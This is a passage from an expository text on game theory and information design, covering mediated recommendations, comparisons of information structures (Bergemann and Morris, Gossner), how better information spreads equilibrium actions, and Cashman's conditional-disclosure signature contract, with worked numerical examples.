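With several players, the mediator also chooses how alike the recommendations are. Suppose two players face the payoffs of the last example, without signals of their own, and each gains an extra ε if both participate. Let both participate whenever the state is good. In the bad state, let each participate with probability p, and let r be the probability that both do. A player obeys a recommendation to participate if

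(1 + ε) − 2p + εr ≥ 0.

If ε is positive, a higher r relaxes this constraint, so the mediator can get the most participation by giving both players the same recommendation. If ε is negative, the lowest possible r is better.

| Extra gain if both participate (ε) | Most participation in the bad state, same recommendation | Most participation in the bad state, recommendations as different as possible |
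|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (complements) | 67% | 62.5% |
| −0.2 (substitutes) | 36% | 40% |

Bergemann and Morris describe this as a choice between public and private signals. When players' decisions to participate are complements, public signals encourage participation better because each player knows that others will participate too. When the decisions are substitutes, private signals let the mediator have players participate at different times, while each thinks the state is probably good.

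### What it means to start with more information

To say that more initial information shrinks the set of outcomes, Bergemann and Morris need an order of information structures. Take two structures, S and T, and suppose each player receives one signal from each. We may choose how the two sets of signals are related, provided that the signals within S keep their original joint distribution in each state, and so do those within T. S is individually sufficient for T if we can choose the relation so that, once a player has seen her S-signal, her T-signal gives her no further information about the state or about the other players' S-signals. (The 2019 survey refers to the others' T-signals here, but the proof needs their S-signals.)

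Suppose players with the S-signals obey a mediator. If they have only the T-signals, another mediator can produce the same outcome by randomly drawing possible S-signals, given the state and the T-signals, and making the recommendations the first mediator would have made. Each player would obey if she knew the S-signal drawn for her. Her T-signal would add nothing to it, so she also obeys when she knows only her T-signal and the recommendation. Every outcome possible under S is therefore possible under T.

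Conversely, if S is not individually sufficient for T, some game has an outcome that is possible under S but impossible under T. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) states both directions as a single equivalence and works out what it implies for using behaviour to test which of two information structures is more informative.

With one player, the order reduces to David Blackwell's comparison of experiments, in which one signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. For example, reversing an 80% accurate signal one-third of the time produces a 60% accurate one.

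With several players, the order can disagree with a comparison of their combined information. Suppose one player sees the result of a fair coin toss. The other sees the same result if the state is good and the opposite result if it is bad. Together the two results reveal the state, but neither alone is evidence about it. This structure and the one with no signals are each individually sufficient for the other, so they allow the same Bayes correlated equilibria, and a mediator could always supply the coin results to players who have no signals.

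### Why this does not contradict the results on similarity

In a coordination game with affine payoffs, more similar signals preserve every cutoff equilibrium and may add new ones, while more initial information removes Bayes correlated equilibria. In the first result, from Basak and colleagues, what each player knows about the state stays fixed, and players receive no signals beyond those in the model. In the second, from Bergemann and Morris, players start out knowing more about the state and may also receive any further signals.

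Individual sufficiency usually cannot rank the structures that Basak and colleagues compare. If S is individually sufficient for T, each player's T-signal is a noisy version of her S-signal. But if both signals are equally informative and each value leads to a different belief about the state, the T-signal cannot add any noise, so the two signals must be the same. If two such structures have different joint distributions, then neither is individually sufficient for the other, and each allows an outcome in some game that the other does not.

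The two depositors in the bank example illustrate the difference. The table shows the expected number who run.

| What depositors know | Further signals | Fewest runners | Most runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signals | none | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| More correlated signals | none | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Nothing | any | 0 | 2 |
| Original or more correlated signals | any | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| The exact state | any | 0.80 | 1.20 |

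The first two rows cover symmetric equilibria in pure strategies, where higher correlation removed the large run. If depositors can receive further signals, the original and the more correlated signals allow the same range of outcomes. That range depends on what depositors know about the bank and narrows as they know more.

To produce the largest run, a mediator tells both depositors to run whenever θ is −½ or ½, and 20% of the time when it is 3/2. A depositor with a high signal who is told to run thinks θ is equally likely to be ½ or 3/2. Since the other depositor is also running, staying would lose ½ if θ is ½ and gain ½ if it is 3/2. She is therefore indifferent between running and staying, and the mediator cannot recommend running more often when θ is 3/2 without making her prefer to stay. This calculation uses only the probability of her own signal in each state, so making the signals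 more correlated does not affect it.

### Comparing information without a mediator

If no mediator can supply missing signals, the two coins matter. Suppose both players win a prize if they make the same choice in the good state or different choices in the bad state. Without signals they win half the time, but they always win if each participates only when her coin shows heads.

*Comparison of Information Structures* (Gossner, 2000) compares structures by the equilibria they support on their own. Gossner calls a structure S richer than a structure T if, in every game, S supports every equilibrium outcome that T does. A richer structure therefore allows more outcomes, whereas one that ranks higher in Bergemann and Morris's order allows fewer. Gossner proves that S is richer than T exactly when T is "faithfully reproducible" from S, which means that all the players can use their signals under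 S to compute signals that reproduce what they would have received under T.

Extra signals do not always make an information structure richer, because players cannot forget what they have seen. In the example with substitutes, a player told to participate obeys partly because she doesn't know what the mediator told the other player. If she could see both recommendations and saw that only she was told to participate, she would infer that the state is bad and stay out.

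More information can also make everyone worse off, which was Gossner's starting point. Suppose a joint venture needs two partners, and the state determines which of them gains 3 and which loses 1. If the two states are equally likely and neither partner knows which is true, each expects to gain 1, so both join. If they learn the state, the one who would lose refuses, and neither gains anything.

Bergemann and Morris explain such cases by separating two effects. More information lets players base their actions on more facts, which makes new outcomes feasible. It also gives them more opportunities to deviate, which rules out some outcomes. With a mediator, who can already provide any information, only the second effect remains. If all players have the same payoff, as in the unilateralist's problem, extra signals cannot make the best equilibrium worse, because the group could ignore them and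 do as well as before.

### How better information spreads out actions

Comparing sets of outcomes does not show how far a particular equilibrium moves. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2017), in *Ex-ante Comparative Statics*, start from the idea that a better-informed person adapts her action more closely to the state, so her action is harder to predict before anyone knows her signal. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2022), in *Bayesian comparative statics*, give conditions under which more precise information for one player spreads out everyone's equilibrium actions. They study games of complements in which a higher state also makes a higher action more attractive.

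For example, suppose two investors each choose an amount to invest, which can be negative. Each investor's best amount is her estimate of θ plus half of what she expects the other to invest. Let θ have a standard normal distribution, and let each signal be θ plus independent normal noise of precision 1. In equilibrium, the standard deviation of each investment is 0.94. If the precision of the first investor's signal rises to 4, the standard deviation of her investment rises to 1.24. The standard deviation of the second investor's investment also rises, from 0.94 to 1.10, although her signal is no more precise. The first investor now follows θ more closely, so a high signal gives the second investor more reason to expect a large investment from the first, and she responds more strongly to her own signal.

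The average investment stays at zero in this example. In other cases it rises or falls as actions spread out, depending on the payoffs. Better information likewise made a single player participate more or less often, depending on the stakes. An 80% accurate signal raises her participation from never to half the time if she stands to gain 1 or lose 2, but lowers it from always to half the time if she stands to gain 2 or lose 1.

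An equilibrium in which higher signals lead to higher actions is not enough to guarantee these results. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno cite work by Roux and Sobel showing that, even in such equilibria, better information does not always affect the spread of actions predictably.

### Publishing names only if enough people sign

A designer who cannot improve what people know before they choose may still be able to change what others learn afterwards. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) studies people who would support a controversial statement in a large group but fear retaliation in a small one. Under a "Social Assurance Contract", an administrator collects signatures privately and publishes all the names at once if enough people sign. Otherwise, nobody outside learns who signed. The contract changes the payoff from taking part when few others do, but unlike a survey,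 it gives people no information about how many others agree with them.

Some committed supporters, the vanguard, take part whatever happens. Cashman asks when everyone else joins. Let y be the total share of the population that takes part, including the vanguard, and let e be the benefit of being publicly associated with the statement. Being named has a cost ℓ(y), which falls as y rises. Speaking openly is worth

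e − ℓ(y).

Signing the contract is worth e − ℓ(y) − k if y reaches the threshold for publication and −k if it does not, where k is the cost of signing.

Each person has a slightly noisy private signal of θ, which measures how favourable conditions are. As the noise vanishes, speaking openly and signing each have a unique cutoff. As in the investment game, a person at the cutoff thinks the share of others who participate is equally likely to take any value, so each cutoff is the state at which her average payoff over these shares is zero.

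In Cashman's example, e is 0.4, ℓ(y) is 1 − y, k is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.6. The vanguard is 0.1 + 0.6θ of the population, and at most 0.2 + 0.8θ could take part. Speaking openly is then worth y − 0.6, which averages −0.45 + 0.7θ, so people speak when θ is above 0.643. At that cutoff, y could be anything from 0.486 to 0.714, and people who speak openly lose if it is below 0.6 and gain if it is above. The contract lowers the cutoff to 0.618 because it removes the losses and leaves only the signing cost.

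| Arrangement | Cutoff state |
|---|---|
| Speaking openly | 0.643 |
| Contract, signing cost 0.01 | 0.582 |
| Contract, signing cost 0.02 | 0.618 |
| Contract, signing cost 0.03 | 0.647 |
| Contract with cost 0.02 that publishes failed lists too | 0.671 |

The contract therefore helps only if signing is cheap enough, and only because failed lists stay private. The existence of a single cutoff also depends on several assumptions:

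- In bad states, the threshold is out of reach even if everyone available signs, and speaking openly does not pay even then.
- In good states, the vanguard reaches the threshold alone and offers enough protection to make signing worthwhile.
- A group that only just reaches the threshold is large enough to protect the people it recruits.
- Signing always has some cost, and the average payoff crosses zero only once as the state improves.

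Iterated elimination can start only because the vanguard can sometimes reach the threshold alone. Otherwise, there would be no signal at which signing was worthwhile regardless of what others did, and there would still be an equilibrium in which nobody outside the vanguard signs. Cashman also analyses a finite group, in which one signature can decide whether the list appears. This version has one symmetric cutoff equilibrium, and a higher signing cost raises the cutoff, but Cashman assumes that payoffs cross zero only once instead of deriving this from the signals.

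All of this requires participation decisions to be complements, so the result may not hold if people would rather free-ride or if the opposition punishes a large group more severely than a small one.

Signers also have to trust the administrator, who could be collecting names for the opposition. In the example, at the state where people are just willing to speak openly, an honest contract is worth only 0.0086 on average to a signer. She would lose 0.514 if her name leaked, because only the vanguard would protect her and she would also bear the signing cost. If she thinks there is more than about a 1.6% chance that the contract is a trap, the contract's cutoff is higher than the cutoff for speaking openly.
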